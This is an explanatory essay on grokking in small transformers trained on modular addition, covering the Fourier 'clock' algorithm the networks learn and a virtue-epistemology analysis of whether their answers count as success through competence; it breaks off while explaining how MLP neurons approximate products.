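# Grokked modular addition networks as a case of success through competence

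## Modular addition and the discovery of delayed generalization

Modular addition means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number, the modulus. Small neural networks can learn it from examples. Under some conditions, they first fit their training examples perfectly while getting most other sums wrong, then much later begin to get the other sums right without any new examples. Researchers call this late change grokking, and they have since analyzed the internal workings of such networks to find out how they add. This makes the networks useful for studying a question in epistemology, the philosophy of knowledge, about when an answer is correct because of an ability rather than for some other reason.

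The ordinary sum of 55 and 71 is 126, and subtracting the modulus of 113 leaves 13. Suppose two networks both output 13. One had this sum among its training examples and has in effect stored the answer. The other applied a procedure that works for any pair of numbers. An observer cannot tell from the output alone which network produced it.

Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives a version small enough to check by hand. With modulus 5, let the training examples be 1 + 2 = 3, 1 + 4 = 0 and 3 + 4 = 2. A lookup table of these three sums and the rule for addition modulo 5 both get every training example right. For 2 + 4, the rule gives 1, but the table has no entry. A correct answer to one new question is weak evidence that a network has learned the rule, because a guess would be right one time in five. Correct answers to many new questions are much stronger evidence.

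### Adding on a clock

Hours on a clock add modulo 12. Five hours after eight o'clock is one o'clock, because the count starts again after twelve. Addition modulo 113 works the same way on a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112, so 112 + 1 = 0.

The task is tiny by the standards of machine learning, with 113 × 113 = 12,769 ordered pairs of inputs and 113 possible answers. A blind guess is right less than 1% of the time. Modular arithmetic remains a standard test bed, as *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking* (2026) notes, because the set of inputs is finite and a researcher can check every one that the network did not train on. Accuracy on unseen sums is therefore an exact count rather than an estimate from a sample. Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, call the task "the fruit fly of grokking".

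### How such a network is built and trained

A neural network is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. For this task, the formula takes in two numbers and outputs 113 scores, called logits, one for each possible answer. The network's answer is the one with the highest logit.

The network receives each number as a one-hot vector, a list of 113 entries that are all 0 except for a 1 in that number's position. In this code 55 is no closer to 56 than to 3, so the network starts with no information about the numbers' order or size, or about how addition wraps around. The first set of weights, the embedding, gives each number its own list of coordinates, which training can move anywhere.

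The networks at issue here are transformers, the type of network behind large language models. A transformer reads a sequence (here *a*, *b* and an equals sign) and keeps a running list of numbers for each position in it. Two kinds of layer update these lists:

- An attention layer moves information between positions. It has several heads, and at the equals sign each head computes how much weight to put on *a* and how much on *b*, then copies in a mixture of the two.
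- An MLP layer (for "multilayer perceptron") works on one position at a time. Each of its neurons forms a weighted sum of the entries in the list and applies an activation function, most simply ReLU(*x*) = max(*x*, 0), which turns negative totals into zero.

A last set of weights converts the list at the equals sign into logits.

Training changes the weights step by step to lower the loss, a measure of error. For one example the loss is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gives the right answer. Each answer's probability is the exponential of its logit divided by the sum of all 113 exponentials. Spreading probability evenly over the 113 answers gives a loss of log 113, or about 4.7. The loss approaches zero as the network grows more confident in the right answer, but it can rise far above 4.7, worse than guessing, if the network is confident in a wrong one.

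Before training, researchers split the table at random into training pairs and held-out pairs. Training adjusts the weights using only the training pairs, and the held-out pairs test generalization, or success on inputs outside the training set. Zhao points out that with a random split of a finite table, failure on the held-out pairs can't be explained by test inputs that come from a different source. A network that fits the training pairs but fails on the rest has not captured the rule that generated the table.

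Weight decay is a training rule that shrinks every weight by a small fraction at every step. A weight keeps its size only if learning from the training examples offsets this shrinkage. Among solutions that fit the examples equally well, weight decay therefore favours those with small weights.

### The discovery

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers to fill in the blanks of operation tables. The networks had two layers, 128 coordinates per position, four attention heads and about 400,000 weights outside the embedding. The team tried a dozen operations, including addition, subtraction and division modulo 97, several polynomials, and the composition of permutations of five objects. Each number or permutation was an abstract symbol with no hint of what it stood for, and the team compares the task to solving a Sudoku. For example, addition modulo 96 and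 multiplication of the non-zero numbers modulo 97 have the same table with the symbols renamed, so a network cannot distinguish them.

The finding was an accident. Two of the researchers, Yuri Burda and Harri Edwards, wanted to know how many sums a model must see before it can add any two numbers, according to MIT Technology Review's *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why* (2024). At first the models memorized the examples and failed on new ones. Some experiments then ran for days instead of hours because nobody had switched them off, and when the pair came back, the models could add. Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines 'Grok' Data?* (2024) adds that the person in charge of the run had gone on vacation and forgotten to stop it. The team's leader, Alethea Power, described their luck at a conference in September 2022: "And by lucky, I mean forgetful."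 The team called the effect "grokking", after a word from Robert Heinlein's 1961 novel *Stranger in a Strange Land*, where to grok something is to understand it so completely that one merges with it.

In Power and colleagues' most striking published example, a network trained on half the table for division modulo 97. It got almost every training pair right in under 1,000 steps. On the held-out pairs, it barely improved on chance until about step 100,000, and it took close to a million steps to match its training accuracy.

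This surprised people because it ran against ordinary practice. Engineers expect a network that trains for too long to overfit, meaning that it fits the peculiarities of its training examples and gets worse on new ones, so they usually stop training when this happens. In the division run, the held-out loss climbed from about step 100 to about step 100,000. That looks like textbook overfitting, and almost anyone watching the curve would have ended the run. Researchers already knew of cases where the held-out loss rises and then falls a second time, but practitioners considered them unusual, and a delay this long was more unusual still. In *Training Neural Networks to Grok*, an article in Communications of the ACM, Ahmed Imtiaz Humayun, a researcher at Rice University, calls the phenomenon "very counterintuitive" on the classical picture of training. Hattie Zhou, who was not involved in the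 work, told MIT Technology Review that perhaps one can never be confident that a model has finished learning.

In the same paper, networks trained on the polynomial *x*³ + *xy*² + *y* modulo 97 memorized their training pairs, but none generalized within the allotted training time, even with 95% of the table to train on. This matters for the puzzle of the two networks because it shows that a network can score perfectly on its training pairs with or without having learned a general method, even when the architecture and training procedure are the same.

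The delay before generalization depended on the amount of training data. For the permutation table, when the training set was around 25–30% of the whole, removing a further 1% of the data lengthened the median time to generalization by 40–50%. With larger training sets, accuracy on training and held-out pairs tended to rise together. Among the training methods that the team compared, weight decay helped most, cutting the number of examples needed to less than half of what most of the alternatives required.

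### The standard example

Power and colleagues reported that the networks generalized, but they did not work out how the networks did it. To find out, researchers turned to a simpler network, which has become the one usually studied. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113. Its embedding gives each number 128 coordinates. It has four attention heads, each working with 32 coordinates, and an MLP layer of 512 ReLU neurons. In total, it has more than 220,000 weights.

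The training set was a random 30% of the 12,769 pairs, or about 3,830 sums, which left some 8,940 held out. The network had over fifty weights per training example, which gave it ample capacity to memorize the training set. Training used AdamW, a common optimizer (the rule that turns errors into weight changes), with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1. Together these two settings shrink each weight by 0.1% per step, which would halve a weight in about 700 steps if nothing else changed it. The run lasted 40,000 epochs, or passes through the training set. Each epoch was a single step because the network processed all the training pairs at once.

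Training accuracy quickly reached 100%. When Nanda and colleagues repeated the run from five random starting points, memorization was complete by about epoch 1,400 every time. Held-out accuracy stayed low for thousands of epochs after that, then climbed to nearly 100% after around 10,000, though the timing varied between runs. By the end of the main run, the held-out loss was about 0.00000024, which means the network gave all the wrong answers combined an average probability of roughly one in four million.

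The trained network's held-out accuracy is far higher than it could get by memorizing the training answers and ignoring the order of the inputs. Ignoring order is the most obvious shortcut and is easy for a transformer to do. It would let a network that has stored the answer to 71 + 55 also answer 55 + 71. But only about 30% of the held-out pairs appear in reverse order in the training set, so memorization with this shortcut would give a held-out accuracy of about 30%.

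The delay is easy to reproduce. *Grokking on modular addition*, a set of public training runs with the same modulus, data fraction and number of epochs, reports that this takes about 21 minutes on one graphics processor. But the delay depends on the training settings. When Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 60% or more of the addition table, it generalized at once, and with 10% or 20% it had still not generalized after 40,000 epochs. With modulus 53, they had to raise the weight decay to 5 before the network generalized at all. With modulus 401, where 30% of the table is a much larger number of sums, it generalized without a delay. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026), which works with addition modulo 97, trains on only 20% of the table because larger fractions make the delay disappear.

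The role of weight decay is less settled. Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking when they trained their network without weight decay or another form of regularization, whereas Power and colleagues' network for modular division eventually generalized without weight decay. So the delay comes from particular training settings, and modular addition itself does not require it.

The delay is still useful for the philosophical question, because it puts both networks from the opening puzzle in one training run. Suppose that 55 + 71 was among the training pairs, and that the network outputs 13 at epoch 2,000 and again at epoch 20,000. The architecture and training examples are the same both times, and only the weights differ. Yet at epoch 2,000 the network would have failed on most sums outside its training set, while at epoch 20,000 it gets nearly all of them right. Does the later network succeed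 through competence, that is, through a standing disposition to get sums of this kind right that is active when it answers? If so, is it the clearest example of such success in any machine?

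## What it means to succeed through competence

The notion of competence in that question comes from virtue epistemology, a family of theories that explain what is good about a belief in terms of the believer's abilities or character. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Epistemology* (1999) presents the field's basic idea that knowing something is believing the truth because of one's intellectual virtue, where "virtue" can mean something as plain as good eyesight. The philosopher Ernest Sosa first proposed the approach in 1980. His version suits a question about networks because it covers performances of every sort and treats belief as a special case.

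### Accurate, adroit and apt

In *Knowing full well*, Sosa (2008) judges an archer's shot in three ways. The shot is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if it shows the archer's skill, and apt if it is accurate because it is adroit. When a shot is apt, the hit itself shows the archer's competence.

A shot can be accurate and adroit without being apt. Suppose a skilled archer releases an arrow well, a gust of wind blows it off course, and a second gust blows it back so that it hits the bull's-eye. The shot is accurate because it hits the target, and adroit because the arrow left the bow with a direction and speed that would have taken it to the bull's-eye in normal conditions. But it would have missed if the second gust hadn't corrected for the first, so it succeeds by luck and is not apt.

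The same can happen with a sum. A pupil works out that 55 + 71 = 13 modulo 113 and types 13. A keyboard fault reverses the digits, and a screen fault reverses them again. The pupil is good at sums, but the screen shows the right answer because the second fault cancelled the first.

A belief is accurate when it is true, and Sosa identifies knowledge with apt belief. This is his answer to Edmund Gettier's 1963 examples of beliefs that are true and justified but do not seem to be knowledge. Turri's *Manifest Failure* adapts a well-known example. Mary sees a man in her husband's chair and concludes that her husband is in the living room. The man is her husband's brother, but her husband happens to be dozing in another chair, out of her sight. As with the two gusts, bad luck would have made her belief false, but good luck makes it true.

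### The parts of a competence

For Sosa, a competence is a disposition, based in the performer, to succeed when one tries. A complete competence has three parts: seat, shape and situation. The seat is the lasting skill, which an archer keeps even while asleep. The shape is the performer's condition at the time, such as being awake and sober. The situation is the surroundings, which for an archer should include enough light, little wind and a reasonable distance to the target. In the 3:16 AM interview *the virtue epistemologist*, Sosa calls the seat "skill".

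Missing a target in the dark does not make someone a worse archer, so a competence always comes with a range of conditions. According to *Sosa's Epistemology in Perspective*, a survey of his work, Sosa held in 2010 that this range depends partly on the conditions under which a society values good performance. That is sensible for archery and eyesight, but it leaves some freedom for anyone who wants to credit a machine with a competence. For example, someone who can answer 55 + 71 modulo 113 and no other sum also has a stable disposition, with a basis in the brain, that works when the person is awake. Seat, shape and situation therefore do not by themselves rule out such a narrow competence.

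An apt performance can still depend on some kinds of luck. Sosa imagines a hunter who has been drinking and shoots in stormy weather. The hunter is just sober enough to keep the skill, and the wind happens to drop. The shot is still apt because the hit manifests the hunter's skill, even though the hunter could easily have lacked it at that moment. A performer can also acquire a skill by luck and still perform aptly. Power and colleagues first saw delayed generalization because somebody forgot to stop a training run. If the network learned a general method this way, it was lucky to learn it, but that luck would not make its later answers lucky.

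### Animal and reflective knowledge

Sosa calls apt belief animal knowledge. Reflective knowledge also requires an apt belief that the first belief is apt. He ranks "knowing full well" above both, because there the person's grasp of their own reliability guides the first belief. His example is Diana, a huntress who must choose which shots to take. If she hits her prey partly because she judged the risk well, her shot is more creditable than one she took recklessly and landed through marksmanship alone. Sometimes she shows competence by not shooting, just as a person sometimes shows it by withholding an answer to a question.

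An archer in a competition cannot choose whether to shoot when the turn comes. The networks that add modulo 113 are in a similar position, because some number always gets the highest logit and so they always produce an answer. If their answers are apt at all, they are apt at the lower level, that of Sosa's animal knowledge.

Philosophers disagree about whether aptness at this level is enough for knowledge. In a standard example, Henry is driving through a county full of fake barns and points out the only real one. Duncan Pritchard objects that Henry's belief is true because of his good eyesight, and so is apt, but that Henry obviously does not know he is looking at a barn. Sosa at first replied that Henry has animal knowledge but lacks reflective knowledge, and by 2021 he was willing to grant Henry both. John Greco, another virtue epistemologist, argues instead that abilities are relative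 to an environment, and that Henry lacks the ability to identify barns by sight in this county.

### What "because" means

Sosa's definition depends on what "because" means. We can see what the main accounts of the word imply by considering three people who each give the correct answer to 55 + 71 modulo 113. The guesser picks 13 at random. The reciter recalls the answer from a memorized list of sums. The calculator adds the numbers to get 126 and subtracts 113.

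Greco takes "because" to indicate a causal explanation. A person believes the truth because of an ability if the ability is an important and necessary part of what caused the true belief, and no other factor is more salient in the explanation. Salience depends on what is abnormal and on the interests of the person asking. If a tiger wanders into an apartment lobby and people panic, the tiger explains the panic, even though people would not have panicked if they did not fear tigers. In Mary's case, the odd coincidence of the brother and the hidden husband is more salient than her eyesight.

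On this account the guesser gets no credit, because chance is the salient cause. The calculator gets credit, and the reciter probably does too, but the reciter's case is less clear because which fact is salient depends on what we want to explain. If a teacher wants to know which pupils did their homework, the salient fact is that the reciter learned the list, but if the teacher wants to know why the answer is right, it may be that whoever wrote the list could add.

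Von Kriegstein (2019), in *Succeeding Competently*, objects to this dependence on the person asking. Whether Charlemagne's conquest of Saxony was an achievement should not change with the conversation. A second objection is to Greco's account of an ability as, roughly, a high rate of success across situations close to the actual one. Being likely to succeed cannot be what makes someone likely to succeed, so an ability in this sense explains nothing. This objection seems less damaging to Sosa than to Greco, because Sosa's competences have a basis in the performer, such as a trained arm or a method of adding, and that basis can cause the success.

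Turri thinks the trouble lies in the word "because" itself, and illustrates this with two cases. In the first, a baby knocks over a glass, which falls and breaks. In the second, someone knocks a glass carafe off a table, and it stays whole because Turri, knowing that glass is fragile, catches it. Both outcomes come about because of fragility, but only the breaking manifests it. An outcome can therefore come about because of a disposition without manifesting that disposition.

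Turri uses a detective story to show that the same gap can exist for competence. Watson examines a crime scene competently and is about to conclude, wrongly, that the murderer has a limp. Holmes knows the murderer has no limp, but he is so pleased with Watson's methodical work that he slips out and kicks the murderer hard enough to give him a permanent one. Watson's belief is now true because he was competent, but he does not know that the murderer has a limp. For Turri, knowledge would also require the truth of the belief to manifest Watson's competence.

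By this standard, the guesser's success manifests no skill at sums, the calculator's manifests skill at addition, and the reciter's manifests memory, at least in part. The weakness of the account is that it does not analyze "manifestation". Von Kriegstein objects that the term may only rename the old problem of saying when competence and success are connected in the right way. Hetherington (2012) objects instead that requiring manifestation commits Turri to a conception of knowledge on which knowers are in effect infallible, whereas Gettier's problem was about fallible knowledge. This second objection matters less if the question is only whether an answer came from a competence, not whether it is knowledge.

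Von Kriegstein's own proposal concerns achievements in general and does not rely on the notion of manifestation. Its main requirements are that the performer's actions make success likely and that the performer acts that way for this reason. The full version adds that the performer must justifiably regard the plan as a good one, and that if an unforeseen event undermines the plan, another event must repair the damage. If a young man sets out to get rich from his business, a new government bans it, and he then inherits a fortune, he has reached his goal, but not competently.

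The first requirement is hard to apply to arithmetic. The guesser's action was to say "13", and since 55 + 71 leaves 13 in every situation, that action was certain to succeed. We can avoid this problem by describing the action as picking a number blindly, which usually fails. The second requirement clearly excludes the guesser, who had no reason to think 13 was a better choice than any other number. The reciter and the calculator both had such a reason, so they meet it. This requirement is also much harder for a machine to meet than anything in Greco or Turri, because the performer must act for reasons.

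So all three accounts exclude the guess and count both the remembered answer and the calculated one as success through competence, though Greco's is less clear about the remembered answer. As they stand, none of them distinguishes a network that has stored its answers from one that adds.

### Remembering a sum and doing it

Most virtue epistemologists would refuse to exclude the reciter by denying that memory is a competence. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists good memory alongside accurate perception among the intellectual excellences, and notes that neither involves inferring a conclusion from existing beliefs. Sosa and Greco both count such faculties as virtues. It would be odd to leave memory out, because people who remember their multiplication tables know that seven eights are fifty-six.

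The difference must then lie in which competence is at work and what it contributes. Suppose the guesser memorizes the lucky 13 and gives the same answer a week later. The guesser's memory has worked perfectly, but the answer is still right only by luck. If the guess had been 14, an equally good memory would have returned 14. Memory explains only why the later answer matches the stored one, so the correctness of the stored answer needs another explanation.

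A recalled answer to a sum is correct because some earlier source supplied the correct answer to that same sum and memory preserved it. When the sum is calculated instead, the answer is correct because it comes from a procedure that also works for other pairs of numbers, so nobody needs to have supplied it beforehand.

Reciting and calculating lead to different mistakes. If one entry on the reciter's list is wrong, the reciter gets only that sum wrong. A calculator who forgets to subtract 113 gets the wrong answer for every pair whose ordinary sum is 113 or more, which is 6,328 of the 12,769 pairs. The reciter also has nothing to recall for a sum that isn't on the list.

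Range alone is not a perfect guide to competence, however. Someone with a very good memory could learn all 12,769 answers and get every sum right without adding. The held-out pairs matter because the network was never given their answers, so it cannot be recalling them.

The line between reciting an answer and doing the sum is also less clear in practice than in the definition. A reciter who ignores the order of the numbers has already gone slightly beyond the list. Most people who do the sum on paper remember that 5 + 1 is 6 and that 5 + 7 is 12, but these are small facts that the procedure can combine to solve sums they have never seen. Someone can use remembered facts and still be doing the sum, as long as the answer to the whole sum is not one of them.

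### Who gets the credit for an answer one was told

If a remembered answer is correct because of its source, perhaps the source deserves the credit. Jennifer Lackey raised a general version of this worry in *Why we don't deserve credit for everything we know* (2007), which argues against the claim, common among virtue epistemologists, that people deserve credit for whatever they know.

In Lackey's main example, Morris arrives at the railway station in Chicago and asks the first adult he sees for directions to the Sears Tower. The passerby, who knows the city extremely well, tells him that the tower is two blocks east. Morris believes this at once and now seems to know where the tower is. But the passerby's knowledge of Chicago best explains why Morris is right, and Morris himself has done very little. Lackey concludes that he has knowledge without deserving the credit for it. Her second example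 is innate knowledge. If evolution had equipped people with some true belief, natural selection, rather than their own faculties, would be the salient explanation of their being right.

Defenders of the credit view have replied in different ways:

- Greco compares Morris to an ice hockey player who taps the puck into an open goal after a teammate's brilliant play. The teammate did most of the work, but the scorer still gets credit for the goal. It is enough that Morris's own abilities had an appropriate part in the success.
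- Sosa gives Morris partial credit. Most of the success belongs to a competence spread over the people in the chain of testimony, much as a touchdown pass manifests the competence of the whole team as well as the quarterback's.
- Wayne Riggs doubts that Morris knows. If someone asked him the way a minute later, it would be out of line for him simply to assert that the tower is two blocks east. Riggs (2009) also separates two senses of credit, praise and attributability. Knowledge requires that being right be attributable to the knower as a cognitive agent, and that can be so where there is nothing to praise.

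Lackey answers all three with a dilemma. If credit is hard to earn, the credit view can explain why Mary does not know that her husband is in the room, but it also denies knowledge to people like Morris. If credit is easy enough for Morris to earn, Mary earns it too. Turri, who finds the hockey reply plausible, makes a related point against Greco. Once the standard drops from being the salient cause to playing an "appropriate" part, someone has to explain what "appropriate" means, and Greco's solution to Gettier's problem no longer provides that explanation.

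The dispute is hard to settle for knowledge in general, but it is less of a problem for sums because it mostly concerns the reciter. The reciter depends on whoever wrote the list, as Morris depends on the passerby, and it is fair to say that a recalled answer is right largely thanks to someone else. The calculator may have learned the method of addition from a teacher, but the teacher never supplied the answer to this sum. The example of innate knowledge does not quite apply to the calculator either, because in that example evolution supplies a finished belief rather than a method for reaching one.

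### Four conditions

The short list below borrows from all of these accounts and helps sort the evidence about a network. None of the philosophers above offers it as a definition.

1. Success: the answer is correct.
2. Breadth: the performer has a competence that covers a kind of task, and not only the case in hand.
3. Manifestation: the correctness of this answer comes about through the exercise of that competence.
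4. Ownership: the competence belongs to the performer.

Breadth matters here because the answer to a sum never changes. A person disposed to say "13" when asked for 55 + 71 will always be right, however they acquired that disposition, so reliability on a single sum counts for very little. Von Kriegstein would resist making breadth a requirement for achievement, and has a good example. A baseball pitcher with a poor record under pressure throws three perfect curveballs when it counts, and this looks like an achievement although the pitcher would usually have failed. But von Kriegstein also distinguishes between whether a particular performance was competent and whether someone is competent at a kind of task. The question about the network at epoch 20,000 is partly of the second sort, and the natural range for it is the whole table of 12,769 sums.

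Manifestation is easy to confuse with breadth. Someone may be able to add modulo 113 and yet answer 55 + 71 by remembering yesterday's answer. That person satisfies the first two conditions, but the answer doesn't manifest the ability to add. A network could be in the same position if it had learned a general method and kept some of its stored answers. High accuracy on held-out pairs would then be good evidence that it had the method, but wouldn't settle whether the method produced its answer to a sum from the training set. Settling that requires finding out how the network produced the answer.

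Ownership can be a modest requirement or a demanding one. Sosa says that bridges, thermostats and hearts can perform well or badly, and he credits a puppet with moving smoothly if its own well-oiled hinges are the reason. In this modest sense, a thing owns a competence if the basis of that competence is inside it. But Sosa also thinks it would be a stretch to call the puppet an agent, because people act for reasons that motivate them and puppets do not. The demanding sense requires agency of this kind, so a thermostat owns its competence only in the modest sense. Whether a trained network meets the demanding requirement depends as much on whether it is an agent as on how it does arithmetic.

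## How the trained network adds

Whether the network's answer to 55 + 71 manifests an ability to add depends on how the network gets to 13. Nanda and colleagues studied the weights of their trained transformer and found a method that nobody had programmed into it and that looks nothing like school arithmetic. The network treats each number as an amount of rotation and adds two numbers by combining their rotations. They call this method "Fourier multiplication" because it represents numbers by sine and cosine waves and combines the waves by multiplying them. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that later papers also call it the "clock" algorithm. The network follows the method closely but not perfectly, and the method is easiest to understand in its ideal form.

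### Rotation instead of remainders

On the clock with 113 hours, each step from one number to the next is a turn of 360/113 degrees, or about 3.19 degrees. Adding 55 and 71 means starting at 0, turning 55 steps, and then turning 71 more. The total of 126 steps is one full turn plus 13 steps, so the hand ends at 13.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) explains that the network needs no separate step for the remainder, because a full turn around the circle leads back to the starting point. The method never produces the number 126, so the network doesn't need to subtract anything.

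The numbers can also go around the circle in a different order. At frequency *k*, each step turns *k* times as far. At frequency 14, for example, the number 1 sits where 14 sat on the first circle, and 2 sits where 28 sat. Adding 113 to a number makes 14 full turns instead of one, which still returns it to the same point. The same holds for any whole-number frequency.

Because the modulus, 113, is prime, every frequency from 1 to 112 gives each number its own place on the circle. With modulus 12, frequency 2 would put 2 and 8 on the same spot. Frequencies *k* and 113 − *k* turn by the same amount in opposite directions and have the same cosines, so only 56 frequencies are distinct. Nanda and colleagues' main network uses five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. When they trained the same design from other random starting weights, it used three or four key frequencies, mostly different ones.

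### The four steps

A network works with lists of numbers, so it represents a point on a circle by its two coordinates. Let *P* be the modulus and let *w*ₖ = 2π*k*/*P*, which is the angle of one step at frequency *k* when a full turn is 2π. The number *a* then sits at the angle *w*ₖ*a*, and its coordinates are the cosine and sine of that angle. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Look up the coordinates of both inputs on each circle: cos(*w*ₖ*a*), sin(*w*ₖ*a*), cos(*w*ₖ*b*) and sin(*w*ₖ*b*).

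2. Combine them into the coordinates of *a* + *b*, using the angle-addition identities from trigonometry:

   cos(*w*ₖ(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*w*ₖ*a*) cos(*w*ₖ*b*) − sin(*w*ₖ*a*) sin(*w*ₖ*b*)

   sin(*w*ₖ(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*w*ₖ*a*) cos(*w*ₖ*b*) + cos(*w*ₖ*a*) sin(*w*ₖ*b*)

3. Score every candidate answer *c* by how close it lies to *a* + *b* on the circle:

   cos(*w*ₖ(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*ₖ(*a* + *b*)) cos(*w*ₖ*c*) + sin(*w*ₖ(*a* + *b*)) sin(*w*ₖ*c*)

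   The score is 1 if the two points coincide and approaches −1 as they get to opposite sides of the circle.

4. Add up each candidate's scores over all the key frequencies. The total is the candidate's logit.

### A sum to do by hand

Modulus 7 is small enough to check every candidate. The ordinary sum of 5 and 4 is 9, which leaves 2. At frequency 1, each step is a turn of about 51.4 degrees. The number 5 has the coordinates (−0.2225, −0.9749), and 4 has the coordinates (−0.9010, −0.4339). The identities in step 2 give:

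- cosine: (−0.2225)(−0.9010) − (−0.9749)(−0.4339) = 0.2005 − 0.4230 = −0.2225
- sine: (−0.9749)(−0.9010) + (−0.2225)(−0.4339) = 0.8784 + 0.0965 = 0.9749

These are the coordinates of 2, so 2 gets a score of 1 on this circle. Its neighbours, 1 and 3, each get 0.623. Modulo 7 there are only three frequencies that really differ, and using all three gives these scores:

| Candidate | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 | Total |
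|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.623 | −0.223 | −0.901 | −0.5 |
| 0 and 4 | −0.223 | −0.901 | 0.623 | −0.5 |
| 5 and 6 | −0.901 | 0.623 | −0.223 | −0.5 |

Every wrong candidate gets the same three scores in a different order. A candidate that scores high on one circle scores low on another, and only the right answer scores high on all three. The same holds for any prime modulus if the network uses every frequency: the right answer scores (*P* − 1)/2 in total and every wrong one scores −0.5.

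Some networks use every frequency. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a simpler network without attention on addition modulo 23, and its neurons covered all 11 frequencies. One-layer transformers typically use far fewer.

### Why one circle is not enough

With modulus 113 and frequency 1 alone, the right answer to 55 + 71, which is 13, still scores highest. But it scores 1 and its neighbours 12 and 14 score 0.998, so a tiny error in the weights could put one of them ahead.

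The network could widen the gap by multiplying all the scores, but to make 13 a million times as probable as 12, it would have to multiply them by nearly 9,000. That takes large weights, which weight decay penalizes. Switching to another single frequency doesn't help, because it only rearranges the labels on the same 113 points of the circle, so two wrong answers still score 0.998. At frequency 14 those answers are 5 and 21, each eight away from 13, because eight steps of 14 make 112, one short of a full turn of 113.

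Adding a second frequency can remove such a near tie. In an example from Nanda and colleagues, frequency 14 barely separates numbers that are eight apart, but frequency 35 puts them on almost opposite sides of the circle. Frequency 35 is poor at separating numbers that are 16 apart, but frequency 52 helps there.

We can follow 55 + 71 on the circle for frequency 14. Multiplying by 14 and taking remainders puts 55 at position 92 and 71 at position 90. Together they make 182 positions, which is one full turn and 69 more, and position 69 is where 13 sits. The other four circles also lead to 13. If all five frequencies have equal weight, which is a simplification, the scores are:

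| Frequency | 13 | 12 and 14 | 5 and 21 | 29 and 110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.712 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.367 | −0.990 | 0.962 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.651 | 0.819 | 0.341 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.692 | 0.986 | 0.945 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.969 | −0.418 | −0.651 |
| Total | 5 | −1.97 | 1.40 | 2.59 |

The numbers next to 13, which nearly tied with it on the first circle, now score much lower. The highest-scoring wrong answers are 29 and 110, and neither scores above 2.59. The gap between 13 and the closest wrong answer has grown from less than 0.002 to about 2.4, so multiplying the scores by 6 is enough to make 13 a million times as probable as any single wrong answer. This is probably one reason why training with weight decay leads to several circles. Beckmann and Queloz call this way of combining circles the "constructive interference trick", after the way waves reinforce each other where their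 crests line up and cancel out elsewhere.

### Which part of the network does which step

Step 1 takes place in the embedding, which stores 128 coordinates for each number. Training can set these coordinates to any values, including cosines and sines, so the network never has to compute a cosine. The five circles need only ten of the coordinates.

Steps 3 and 4 are also easy, because cos(*w*ₖ*c*) and sin(*w*ₖ*c*) are fixed numbers for each candidate *c*. The network can store them in the weights from the MLP neurons to the logits. Those weights multiply the coordinates of *a* + *b* by the stored numbers and add up the results, which completes both steps.

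Step 2 is the difficult one because it requires multiplying a quantity that depends on *a* by one that depends on *b*, and a layer of weights can only multiply its inputs by fixed numbers. The transformer can multiply these quantities in two ways, one in the attention layer and one in the MLP layer.

Let *A* be the share of *a* in the mixture that an attention head copies to the equals sign. The share of *b* is then about 1 − *A*, since the equals sign's own share is less than half a percent. Nanda and colleagues found that *A* is close to ½ plus a wave of a single frequency in *a*, minus the same wave in *b*. The head multiplies these shares by the information it copies, which also consists of waves, so it multiplies waves in *a* by waves in *b*.

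A simplified case shows how this helps. Write *w* for *w*ₖ, and suppose that *A* = ½ + *α*(cos *wa* − cos *wb*), where *α* is a constant, and that the head copies the sine coordinates. Its output is

*A* sin *wa* + (1 − *A*) sin *wb* = ½(sin *wa* + sin *wb*) + *α*(cos *wa* − cos *wb*)(sin *wa* − sin *wb*).

Multiplying out the last two brackets gives −(sin *wa* cos *wb* + cos *wa* sin *wb*), along with terms that involve only one of the inputs. The part in brackets equals sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)), by the identity in step 2. Later weights can reverse the minus sign.

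Two of the four heads do this kind of multiplication, one at frequency 35 and one at 52. The other two copy nearly identical information, and when one attends more to *a*, the other attends more to *b* by the same amount. These differences cancel, so together the two heads pass on the coordinates of both inputs on all five circles. Nanda and colleagues suspect that weight decay keeps the embedding small and that these two heads compensate by amplifying the coordinates. If so, the products for frequencies 14, 41 and 42 must come from the MLP layer.

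### How neurons approximate a product

A single ReLU neuron cannot multiply two inputs. Nanda and colleagues identified the waves that enter and leave the MLP layer but did not explain how the layer turns one set into the other, as Yip, Agrawal and colleagues point out in *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024). Researchers have since found explanations in simpler networks, where attention is fixed or absent and the MLP layer has to do all the multiplying. These explanations probably apply to Nanda and colleagues' transformer too, but they may not fit it exactly because its attention heads do some of the multiplying.

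A network can produce the product of two quantities by squaring their sum, since (*u* + *v*)² = *u*² + *v*² + 2*uv*. ReLU doesn't square its input, but part of it behaves similarly. It equals ½*x* + ½|*x*|, where |*x*| is the size of *x* without its sign. Like *x*², |*x*| is the same for *x* and −*x* and grows with distance from zero.

He and colleagues replaced ReLU with other functions in their trained network for addition modulo 23, without retraining it. The network still got every sum right with |*x*| or *x*². With *x* or *x*³, which change sign when *x* does, accuracy dropped to about 4%, no better than guessing among 23 answers. The network therefore relies on the |*x*| half of ReLU, and the ½*x* half cancels out across neurons.

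A typical neuron in these networks works at one frequency. It adds a wave in *a* to a wave in *b*, each shifted by an angle *φ*, called the phase:

cos(*wa* + *φ*) + cos(*wb* + *φ*).

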